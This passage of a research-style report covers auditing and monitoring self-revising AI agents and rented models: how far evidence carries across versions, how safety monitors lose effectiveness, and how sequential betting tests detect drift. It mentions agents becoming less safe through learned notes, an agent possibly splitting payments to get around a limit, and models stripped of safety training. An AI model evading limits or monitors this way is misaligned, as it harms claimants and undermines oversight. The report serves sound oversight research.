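The insurer holds the agent's notes itself, but it may have much less control over the model that reads them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how long a fairness audit of a rented model stays accurate. Language models from five providers received a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that, with 248,400 requests in total.

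Only one of the four models in the first round, a version of GPT-4.1, was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. In the first round, it had invested 0.47 standard deviations more in founders from elite universities, and a year later that gap was 0.37. It had also invested 0.30 standard deviations more in founders with French names than in those with white American names, but that gap had disappeared.

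These differences could have come from the audit instead of the model. Facchini ruled out a change in the wording by comparing the saved prompt files from both years, which were byte-for-byte identical. The repeat after five weeks showed how much the results varied over a short period with the same code and settings. The elite advantage barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38, and the French result changed about four times as much over the year as over the five weeks.

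A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the years ($p = 0.005$), but no single effect passed the stricter test that allowed for the small number of founder names. No record shows which model produced the 2025 responses, so Facchini can't tell whether the provider changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

A single repeat also gives only limited evidence of how much results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within the five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same, and Facchini could not say whether this was a real change or noise.

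An audit that used only one measure of bias would misread how replacement models changed. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more on average, and its successor only about €9,000 more. But the gap in how often the two groups received anything grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, so that finding lasted much longer than any measurement of how strongly they did so.

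Customers can't count on hearing about a change in time. The notice periods in providers' documents ranged from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave three months instead of the promised six. Facchini coded these documents alone, with help from a language model, and developed the study's theory after the first two rounds of data. The practical advice doesn't depend much on that theory. It consists of four routines for organisations that use rented models:

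1. Choose a version that the provider promises not to change, if there is one, and log the model behind every answer.
2. Treat a retirement notice, a redirection to another model or a changed technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit.
3. Audit the decision itself as well as the amount, because bias can move from one to the other.
4. Keep the prompt, its version and the scoring rules, so that a later auditor can tell a change in the model from a change in the measurement.

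For the claims agent, the third routine would mean comparing both how often it pays each group and how much.

### Gradual and abrupt change

Regular checks could track some of these changes because they were gradual. The self-trained models became less safe over 200 steps, and the office assistants' violations increased as their memories grew. But Zhao and colleagues' agents changed fastest at the beginning. An auditor who first tested such an agent after three months might find it stable, and would need a test from before its first note to see that it had become less safe.

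The refund agent and the replacement of a rented model are different because there may be no decline to notice beforehand. The refund case is only one simulated run, but it has a plausible cause that could arise in real work, and providers do replace models on a particular day. A scheduled check would still find a lasting change, but later.

The delay can be expensive. Suppose a bad lesson makes the claims agent wrongly pay 2% of its claims, and the lesson is equally likely to arise on any day. With a check every three months, the agent decides about 4,500 claims on average between learning the lesson and the next check, and wrongly pays 90 of them. With a monthly check, it wrongly pays 30. Each check also has to include enough claims to find the fault. Ten random test claims would have only an 18% chance of revealing it, while about 150 would have a 95% chance.

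Periodic checks are therefore reasonable for detecting slow drift, if they use the same test claims each time and start before the agent has learned anything. They are not enough on their own for an agent that can change after one case. The insurer should also test the agent whenever the provider changes the model, and test new notes before letting the agent use them. Monitoring results continuously could shorten the delay further.

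If the insurer has saved the memory after every claim, an auditor who finds a lasting change can also work out when it began. He runs the same tests on the memory saved halfway through the record, sees which half contains the change, and repeats the process on that half. With 3,000 saved memories, twelve rounds are enough to find the note after which the agent's behaviour changed, as long as each round includes enough test claims to tell the old behaviour from the new.

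## Which earlier evidence still counts after a system has revised itself?

An auditor who finds the note that changed the agent's behaviour still has to decide how much weight to give results from before it. Financial auditors face an easier version of this problem every year when they decide whether last year's test of a company's software still counts.

### The rule for unchanged controls

Auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201* when they audit a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Some controls are entirely automated, such as a program that blocks any invoice without a matching purchase order. Under a strategy the PCAOB calls benchmarking, an auditor who tested that program last year may conclude without repeating the test that it still works. The auditor must first verify that the program has not changed since then. The company also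 needs effective controls over who can alter and run its programs, and someone has to keep testing those controls.

Benchmarking makes sense because a program doesn't get tired or careless. If it handled an input correctly last year and nothing has changed, it will do so again this year, so the auditor can check for changes instead of retesting the program. A reliable record of when the company compiled its programs may be enough to show that nothing has changed. Benchmarking suits purchased software especially well if the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code.

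The auditor also has to consider the data a program uses. A program that calculates interest can go wrong without any change to its code if somebody edits its table of rates. Even an unchanged control eventually needs a new test, because its surroundings may change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file of positive amounts, which stops working once negative amounts appear.

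The claims agent fails the condition about changes because its memory, which serves the same purpose as the rate table, grows after every claim. The agent will always differ from the version tested last week, so the auditor loses the usual reason for skipping a new test, even though the difference doesn't mean the agent has become worse. Retesting after every change is reasonable for a program that changes once a year, but not for an agent that changes 100 times a day.

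### Six versions with 500 decisions each

For simplicity, suppose that the agent adds its notes to its memory only after every 500 claims. The 3,000 clean decisions then come from six versions. By the rule of three, 500 clean decisions support an error rate below about 0.6% for each version.

The pooled record does support a tighter bound, but for a different quantity. If $p_i$ is the error rate of version $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average of the six rates, the chance of a clean record is

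$$\prod_{i=1}^{6}(1-p_i)^{500} \le (1-\bar p)^{3000},$$

because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The bound of 0.1% for 3,000 clean claims therefore still holds, but only for the average error rate. One version could have been much worse than the average. If five versions were perfect and the other made a serious error on 0.6% of claims, the record would be clean about 5% of the time.

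The insurer wants to know about the seventh version, but $p_7$ does not appear in the formula, so the record is compatible with any value of $p_7$, including 1. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because the eighth version is about to replace the seventh by the time the seventh has made 500 clean decisions.

To use the 3,000 decisions, the auditor needs a carry-over assumption, a stated reason for treating evidence about an earlier version as evidence about a later one. The auditor also needs to know which version made each decision. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging the software's version and configuration with every decision. For the agent, the log must also include the state of its memory.

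### The assumption that a new version is no worse

The strongest assumption is that the revisions made no difference, which lets the auditor treat the six versions as one. A slightly weaker assumption is that each version is certainly no worse than the one before. Then $p_7$ can't exceed any of the earlier rates, so it can't exceed their average, and the 0.1% bound applies to the seventh version too.

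Few people could be certain of either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out what follows if the new version is only probably no worse. The paper is about self-driving cars, whose developers update the software while road tests are still running. The auditor states a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse, in addition to the confidence $\theta$ that the old version met the strict goal $\varepsilon$. The required limit $b$ now applies to the new version.

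The most pessimistic prior that fits these beliefs contains three possibilities:

- Both versions just meet the strict goal, with probability $\theta+\phi-1$.
- Both versions just miss the required limit, with probability $1-\theta$.
- The old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the limit, with probability $1-\phi$.

After $n_A$ clean cases with the old version and $n_B$ with the new one, the auditor's confidence that the new version is within the limit is at least about

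$$\frac{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-b)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-b)^{n_B}}.$$

The last term, which covers an almost perfect old version followed by a bad new one, contains $n_B$ but not $n_A$. We would expect a clean old record in that case, so only new cases can count as evidence against that possibility.

In the paper's example, the auditor wants 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about one every 92 million miles. The auditor is 90% confident that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and it has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to establish the claim for that version. If the auditor is certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

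The same formula applies to the claims agent. Suppose the agent did not change during all 3,000 claims and then revised itself once. The auditor was 90% confident beforehand that the old version erred at most once in 10,000 claims, and now wants 95% confidence that the new one errs less than once in 1,000.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean claims needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
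| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 560 |
| 90% | 1,350 |
| 80% | 2,240 |

Being 90% confident that the new version is no worse than its predecessor is a weaker belief than being 90% confident that it meets the strict goal. The auditor therefore needs more clean claims in this table at 90% confidence than the 830 in the earlier calculation for a single version, which assumed the stronger belief. Comparing the two figures can make it seem that the auditor would do better to discard the old record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues discuss this apparent paradox and advise against discarding knowledge, though they think comparing the results with and without it can be informative.

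A longer error-free record from the old version can also increase the number of clean claims needed from the new one. If the old version had handled 30,000 claims without an error instead of 3,000, an auditor with 90% confidence in "no worse" would need about 4,290 further clean claims rather than 1,350. A record that long is much more likely if the old version was almost perfect than if it erred once in 10,000 claims, so it makes the third possibility more likely relative to the others.

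### Moving evidence to a new setting

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method when a system stays the same and its surroundings change. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city during autumn and winter, and its assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer. Unlike the 2020 model, theirs also includes a direct belief about performance in the new setting. The inputs are:

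- The car must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer.
- The assessor is 80% confident, for each season separately, that it fails in at most one in 10,000.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
- The car has completed up to 1,000 winter scenarios and up to 500 summer scenarios, all without a failure.

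With these inputs, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones, so the old evidence counts about an eighth as much as new evidence. Its benefit levels off as more of it accumulates.

The confidence levels in the example seem too high, however. The paper gives a guaranteed minimum of 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios alone and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios added. With the same inputs, the formula for a single system gives only 82.7% for the summer scenarios alone. With the winter scenarios included, a prior that meets every stated condition gives 84.7%, and the guaranteed minimum can't be higher than that. This prior puts 70% on the car just meeting the strict goal in both seasons, 10% on it just missing the limit in both, 10% on it being perfect in winter but just missing the limit in summer, and 10% on it always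 failing in winter but meeting the goal in summer. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the exchange rate is roughly right, but an auditor should recompute the guarantee before relying on it.

The 90% is also a judgement. It can't be derived from the fall from 14% to 9%, and summer might bring conditions that the list of difficult scenarios leaves out, such as more cyclists or low evening sun. The car's software stays fixed, so the example doesn't cover self-revision. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

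### What would justify "no worse"

Regulators rely on similar assumptions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a new medical device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and transport engineers ask whether a changed system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI may not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that the device and transport rules don't specify how much weight a judgement of equivalence should have when new evidence arrives.

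For ordinary software, an engineer can often justify the assumption by reading the change and showing that it affects only one function. Nobody can do this for retrained weights. Changes to the claims agent's memory are easier to assess, because a note can affect a claim only if the search retrieves it. If the search retrieves the same notes for a claim as it did before the revision, the model receives the same input, and the old evidence still applies as long as the model itself is unchanged.

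For the other claims, the auditor can run both versions and compare their decisions. The new version can only make a serious error if the old one made it too or if the two disagree. So

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + P(\text{the versions disagree and the new one is seriously wrong}).$$

Suppose the auditor replays 3,000 claims that neither version has seen, and the two versions disagree on 12. People need to examine only those 12. If the new version made no serious error on any of them, the last term is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the old version was the agent's sixth, which had a bound of 0.6%, adding the two gives a bound of 0.7% for the seventh, with at least 90% confidence. This is a better basis for a carry-over assumption than an impression that the agent is learning, but it covers only the mix of claims in the replay and would probably miss a condition that occurs in one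 claim in 100,000.

A vendor is more likely to offer evidence that the new version is better on average, but that isn't enough. Suppose a revision halves the agent's minor errors from 2% of claims to 1% but introduces a serious error on one claim in 500. The total error rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, although the agent has become much more dangerous. A test on 1,000 claims would probably show the improvement, and it would have a 14% chance of including no serious errors. "No worse" therefore has to refer to the kind of error in the claim under audit. Learning can easily improve one thing and damage another, as it did for the coding agents whose saved skills made them both more useful and more harmful.

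Small losses can also add up over successive updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a test that accepts an update if no measure is worse than in the current version by more than a set margin and at least one is better. They simulated a diagnostic program with a margin of five percentage points for two measures, the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and eight lowered them by five. The program kept getting worse when each update was compared only with the version before it. Requiring a comparison with every earlier approved version prevented this. An auditor who wants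 to carry evidence forward should likewise compare the latest version with the one that produced the evidence.

The chances that revisions did harm add up, just as losses do. If the auditor allows a 5% chance that each revision made the agent worse, there could be up to a 30% chance that at least one of six revisions did. If the agent revises itself after every claim, keeping the total chance to 5% over 3,000 revisions would require the auditor to put the chance of harm from each one at no more than one in 60,000, and nobody has strong enough evidence to do that for a single revision.

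It helps to write the doubts down. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced templates for arguing that autonomous systems with learned components are safe, including one for systems that change over time. They call a reason for doubting a claim a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as when the new version, in a replay, pays a forgery that the old one refused. Others weaken the support for it, as when the auditor discovers that the replay included no flood claims. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to turn such doubts into a level of confidence is very much a research topic, so an auditor who uses a figure for $\phi$ should show how the conclusion changes with other figures, as in the table above.

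After a serious error, the vendor may fix the agent and ask the auditor to start again with a clean record. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In the simple calculation used for the claims agent, which approach is more cautious depends on when the error happened. With one error in the record, a 95% bound of 0.1% takes about 4,740 claims, rather than the 3,000 needed with no errors. If the error came at claim 500, the agent needs another 4,240 clean claims, more than the 3,000 it would need after starting again. If it came at claim 2,500, the agent needs only 2,240 more, so starting again is stricter. The auditor can require whichever number is larger.

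### Evidence that outlasts a revision

Some audit evidence doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves, so it can still count after a revision, even without assuming that the revised agent is no worse than the original.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the claims agent | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No serious error in 500 claims | Any revision, unless a carry-over assumption holds |
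| Test material | Old claims with verified answers | The agent learns from those claims, or the right answers change |
| Update procedure | No note enters the memory before passing a set of tests | The insurer changes the procedure, or someone bypasses it |
| External limit | The payment system rejects any claim payment over $10,000 that a person has not approved | Someone changes the limit, or the agent finds a way around it |

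The insurer's 3,000 checked claims are now much less useful for testing the agent, because its memory contains a lesson from each one. The agent might do well on them and badly on new claims. An insurer that expects to retest its agent should therefore set some claims aside from the start so that the agent can't learn from them.

Evidence about the update procedure lasts longer because the procedure can stay the same while the notes change. If the insurer tests every note before use, the auditor can examine that test once and then check that staff still follow it, much as a financial auditor does with controls over program changes. This shows what each note had to pass, but a harmful note could still have passed. A clean claims log doesn't show that the procedure works either. AS 2201 requires an auditor to test a control directly, rather than infer that it is effective because other checks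 found no errors in the accounts. The insurer's auditor could submit a bad note and see whether the procedure stops it.

The payment limit is an ordinary program outside the agent, so it suits the benchmarking rule well. At 100 claims a day, it caps the agent's unapproved payments at $1 million a day. That is a weak guarantee if typical claims are small, and it doesn't protect honest claimants whom the agent refuses. But the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so 3,000 more notes won't weaken it. The auditor must check that none of the agent's tools can change the limit, and that the limit applies to the total paid on each claim, since the agent could otherwise split a large payment into several small ones.

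Earlier evidence about a separate program that tries to detect the agent's mistakes is less durable, even if nobody changes that program. Engineers often pair a learned system with such a safety monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a monitor can work from outside the system, using its own sources of information to check explicit safety rules. The share of dangerous situations the monitor catches depends on which mistakes the system makes, so a share measured on one version may not hold for later ones.

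Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated the problem in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a fixed monitor used laser measurements to brake when a crash seemed imminent. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often per kilometre than the second. With the monitor switched on, the fifth version crashed 18% more often than the second. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, so the monitor's success rate on the remaining ones fell from 75% to 60%.

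An assessor who assumed that the monitor's success rate was unchanged would have underestimated the last network's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all four levels of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was unrealistically dangerous and that they proved only that this can happen, not that it is common. Every version of the car was still safer with the monitor than without it. The insurer could have the same problem with a fraud filter that checks the agent's payments. If the agent learns to refuse the crude forgeries that the filter used to catch, the filter will catch a smaller share of the forgeries that the agent still accepts. The auditor would therefore have to test the agent and the filter together after each revision, even though the filter had never changed.

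## Can monitoring keep audit evidence up to date?

The claims agent revises itself about 100 times a day, so nobody can repeat a full set of tests after every revision. But the insurer's staff check each decision, which gives about 100 new results a day. An auditor could use these results to notice when a statement that held at the last audit stops being true. One such statement might be that the agent makes a serious error on at most 0.1% of claims.

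### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The usual tool for comparing an error rate with a limit is a significance test. If the agent is within its limit, a test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the agent is over it (a false alarm). That figure holds for a single test on a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. If he tests each month's claims separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

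Rerunning the test on the whole record after every new claim doesn't help. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true statement eventually. To keep the total false-alarm rate from exceeding 5%, the auditor could make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the permitted rate. But by the tenth test that rate would be about 0.005%, and only very strong evidence would set off the alarm.

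### Betting against the agent

An e-process lets the auditor check the evidence as often as he likes. It works like a betting game in which he starts with one unit of play money and bets, claim by claim, that the agent exceeds its limit. The bets must be set so that he can't expect to gain if the agent is within the limit. If he still ends up with much more than he started with, that is evidence that the agent exceeds the limit, and the more he has, the stronger the evidence.

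For the claims agent, he could bet that the error rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. After each decision, he multiplies his wealth by the probability of that result at a rate of 1%, divided by its probability at 0.1%:

$$\text{serious error: } \frac{0.01}{0.001} = 10, \qquad \text{clean decision: } \frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.991.$$

If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, his wealth stays the same on average, because $0.001 \times 10 + 0.999 \times \frac{0.99}{0.999} = 1$. If the true rate is lower, he loses money on average.

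Let $W_t$ be his wealth after $t$ claims. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states that if the agent stays within its limit,

$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the alarm sounds when his wealth reaches 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose he had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If he stopped as soon as he got there, his expected wealth would be more than one unit, which is impossible if none of the bets favour him. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasts.

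After $k$ errors and $n$ clean decisions, his wealth is $10^k(0.99/0.999)^n$. The alarm sounds if an error arrives before too many clean decisions have eaten into his money:

| Serious errors so far | Alarm sounds if clean decisions so far number at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | 177 |
| 3 | 432 |
| 4 | 686 |

If the agent errs on 1% of claims from the start, the alarm sounds after about 280 claims on average, or three days' work, by which time the agent has made about three serious errors. But the bet is poor at detecting lower error rates. Below about 0.39%, the auditor loses more on clean decisions than he wins on errors, so an agent that errs on 0.3% of claims, three times its limit, might never set off the alarm. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the failure rate from earlier results and adjusts the bet to match.

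The limit on false alarms holds as long as, at every claim, the chance of a serious error given everything that has happened so far is at most 0.1%. The agent's memory can change in any way that meets this condition. However, a storm that produces thirty nearly identical claims could set off the alarm even if the agent's long-run error rate is acceptable, because after an error on one such claim, an error on the next one becomes very likely.

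### Noticing a change after a long clean record

A good record makes this simple monitor slow to detect a later problem. After 3,000 clean decisions, the auditor has less than two trillionths of a unit left to bet. If a bad note then raises the error rate to 1%, he has to win back his losses before he can detect the change. Detection takes about 2,200 claims on average, with about 22 serious errors, compared with 280 claims and three errors for an auditor who had just started betting.

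He could start again each month with a fresh unit, but then each month would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Change-detection methods restart the bet without this cost. In the version that Zhou and colleagues adapt from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, developed in the 1960s, the auditor divides his original unit into many small stakes and begins a new bet with one of them at every claim. If $w_j$ is the stake for the bet that begins at claim $j$, and $E_{j:t}$ is what one unit placed on that bet has become by claim $t$, his total is

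$$W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\,E_{j:t}, \qquad \text{where all the stakes add up to 1.}$$

Ville's inequality still applies because the bettor never stakes more than one unit in total. A bet that starts just before the agent gets worse has lost little by then, so it can grow quickly.

Suppose he plans for 10,000 claims and gives each an equal stake of 0.0001. If the error rate rises to 1% after 3,000 clean decisions, the alarm now sounds about 500 claims and five errors later. But if the agent was bad from the beginning, the alarm takes about twice as long as it would with the single bet.

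Another remedy is to bet less when there is little evidence of a problem. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) do this in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, which monitors whether a model treats two groups alike. At each step, the auditor sees one decision for each group, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, and multiplies his wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(Y_0 - Y_1).$$

$\lambda$ is his stake, which he sets from earlier results and keeps between −0.5 and 0.5. If he stakes 0.2 on the first group doing better, his wealth rises by 20% when only the first group's applicant is approved, falls by 20% when only the second group's is, and otherwise stays the same. The stake starts at zero and remains small while the groups do equally well, so his wealth stays near one unit and he can react quickly to a later change. A small gap still takes a long time to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the detection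 time.

### Monitoring for unfairness, changed behaviour and weak spots

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated permutation tests, a common kind of significance test, on data about credit, health insurance and the US census. Without correction, the repeated tests sometimes found unfairness sooner, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. With the halving correction, they were usually slower than the betting method. In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds of decisions. The betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit, but even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded theirs, because permutation tests assume that the data don't change over time. The betting method doesn't guarantee an alarm if a gap opens and then closes again.

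An insurer may want to watch many groups or types of claim at once. If the auditor runs a separate bet for each of 20 types, the standard correction raises the alarm level from 20 to 400, which roughly doubles the time to detection. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* by Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) studies better ways to combine the bets. Averaging the 20 wealths is never slower than the standard correction, since a single wealth of 400 brings the average to at least 20. Multiplying them detects a problem much faster when the agent gets slightly worse at everything, but losing bets on the types it still handles well can hide a problem with one type. Bharti and colleagues therefore built a test that balances the two approaches.

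The same technique can detect changes in a language model's behaviour with only black-box access. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to an old and a new version and use a separate program to score each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores to tell the versions apart, and its bets on the next batch of scores determine the auditor's wealth. The auditor can also set a tolerance for small changes.

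Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, they detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered versions took fewer prompts. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They also trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. The most toxic version was trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than the version deliberately trained to refuse less.

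This test detects changes whether or not they are harmful. In one experiment, it distinguished a translation model from a better one within about 100 samples in nearly every run. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate. The auditor also needs a trustworthy way to score the behaviour and continued access to the old version. Customers of rented models often lose that access, as Facchini's repeated fairness audit showed.

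Zhou and colleagues consider auditors who choose each test case after seeing earlier results, as people do when they suspect a weak spot. These auditors bet that some group making up at least a given share of cases (5% in the experiments) has accuracy below a required level. The limit on false alarms holds however they pick the groups and whenever they stop. But they can't use these hand-picked cases to estimate the system's overall error rate.

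One test of this approach used a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that didn't know the categories learned to concentrate on those where the program did worst. In a separate simulation based on science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

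In that simulation, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the weak spot and passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass is good evidence of reliability across all sufficiently large groups only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failure wherever one exists. Even then, a pass would not show whether the system is reliable for smaller groups, such as the one claim in 100,000 with the tax on a separate page.

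### Comparing an old version with a new one

All these monitors need someone or something to judge the results, and human judgement is usually the most expensive option. When the insurer updates its agent, it can save much of this work by replaying the same claims through both versions, as before, and having people check only the claims on which the versions disagree, because the others can't change the difference between their error rates.

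In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) turns this into a monitor that the auditor can stop at any time. Let $\Delta$ be the new version's error rate minus the old one's, and $\rho$ the fraction of cases on which they disagree. Then

$$|\Delta| \le \rho.$$

In the first stage, the auditor only counts disagreements. If he can show that $\rho$ is below the increase in errors he would tolerate, he can approve the update without anyone checking the answers. Otherwise, people check a random sample of the disagreements. Sampled cases that were less likely to be selected count for more, which keeps the estimate of $\Delta$ unbiased.

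Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 audits with 785 pairs of models, using a tolerance of one percentage point in the main tests. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no human labels. In the 163 where the versions disagreed most, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. The method caught 651 of 660 harmful updates within 5,000 cases and raised no false alarm in 2,406 opportunities. One kind of harmful update compressed part of the model, a change an engineer might have assumed was safe, and typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

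These results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and the largest language model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a typical commercial model. The method works for decisions such as how much to pay, but its guarantees don't cover open-ended text, so the agent's letters to claimants would need another check. A tolerance of one percentage point is also much too loose for serious errors, because an update that raised their rate from 0.1% to 1% would count as acceptable.

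Balachandran shows how to divide the permitted chance of a mistake among an unlimited series of updates, so that the auditor probably never gives a false verdict. But small losses that are each within the tolerance can still add up, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulation, so the auditor should also compare the latest version with the original.

The choice of which disagreements to check must not depend on how they turned out. If the insurer reviews a decision because the claimant complained, bad outcomes will be overrepresented and the guarantee will no longer hold. Staff can still follow up complaints, but the auditor must exclude those cases from the calculation unless the sampling plan would have selected them anyway.

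### Why more conclusions can mean more mistakes

A paired comparison is reliable only if its statistics are sound. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) examined audits that test whether updating a model widened or narrowed the gap between two groups, compared with keeping the original model. Because they simulated the data, they could closely approximate the real change and check each audit's conclusion against it.

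In one setting, 2,000 audits were run, and a 95% interval for the change was calculated in two ways for each. Both methods used the same observations and random resamples. The second reflected the first interval about the estimate, so the two intervals had the same width. An audit counted as conclusive if its interval lay entirely within a margin of half a percentage point or entirely on one side of it.

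| Result in 2,000 audits | First interval | Reflected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the real change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Share of conclusions that were wrong | 3.7% | 10.3% |

The reflected interval gave nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but its conclusions were also more likely to be wrong. In 13 cases, the audit wrongly concluded that updating had reduced the gap. An auditor who preferred the reflected interval because it produced fewer inconclusive results would have chosen the less reliable method. In the other settings, reflecting the interval sometimes made it more accurate, so neither method was always better.

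Part of the difficulty comes from measuring the size of a gap but not its direction. Even if two groups have the same true approval rate, one will have a higher rate by chance in almost any sample, so the measured gap is nearly always above zero. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of five points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original appears to have a gap of about two points on average, so the increase looks like three points instead of five. Averaging over more periods reduces the random variation but not this bias, so auditors become more confident in the wrong figure.

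Balachandran's saving also doesn't apply to these comparisons. The disagreements show how much each group's rate has changed, but an auditor also needs each model's actual rates to know whether the gap grew or shrank. The gap can also shrink because the model now treats one group worse, so Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's results as well as the gap.

### What monitoring cannot catch

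Rare harms take too long to detect. Suppose the limit is one serious error in 100,000 claims and the real rate rises to one in 10,000. A bet like the one above would need about 28,000 claims to set off the alarm, or nine months at the insurer's pace. Checking only some of the claims also delays the alarm. If staff check a random tenth of them, the original alarm for a 1% error rate takes about 28 days instead of three.

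Missed errors can be worse than unchecked decisions, because the monitor counts them as clean. If the true rate of serious errors is 1% and staff recognise only half of them, detection takes more than five times as long. If they recognise fewer than about 39%, the auditor loses money on average and the alarm may never sound. A steady clean log could therefore mean that the agent is doing well or that its errors have become harder to recognise.

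Vadlamani and colleagues warn that the correct answers may also arrive late or not at all. If a type of fraud is usually discovered six months after payment, the agent will have decided another 18,000 claims before the first evidence appears. At an error rate of 1%, about 180 of those decisions would be serious errors. If an honest claimant gives up after a refusal, the correct answer may never arrive. Tracking disagreements between versions or changes in the agent's behaviour can give an earlier warning, but somebody still has to find out whether the change is harmful.

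A monitor can also miss a problem because it measures the wrong thing. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe a simple agent that moves left or right along a line. Its designers expect a move to succeed between 65% and 85% of the time. A wind then raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often in each direction, its overall success rate is still 75%, so a monitor that measures only that rate would not detect the change. The claims agent could similarly get worse at flood claims while getting better at burst-pipe claims.

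Even a well-designed monitor detects harm only after it has happened. With the auditor's original bet, the alarm sounds only after at least two serious errors, and usually about three. An insurer can probably tolerate three overpayments, but a hospital might not accept three avoidable deaths. For harms that must not happen even once, limiting what the system can do is more useful than an alarm.

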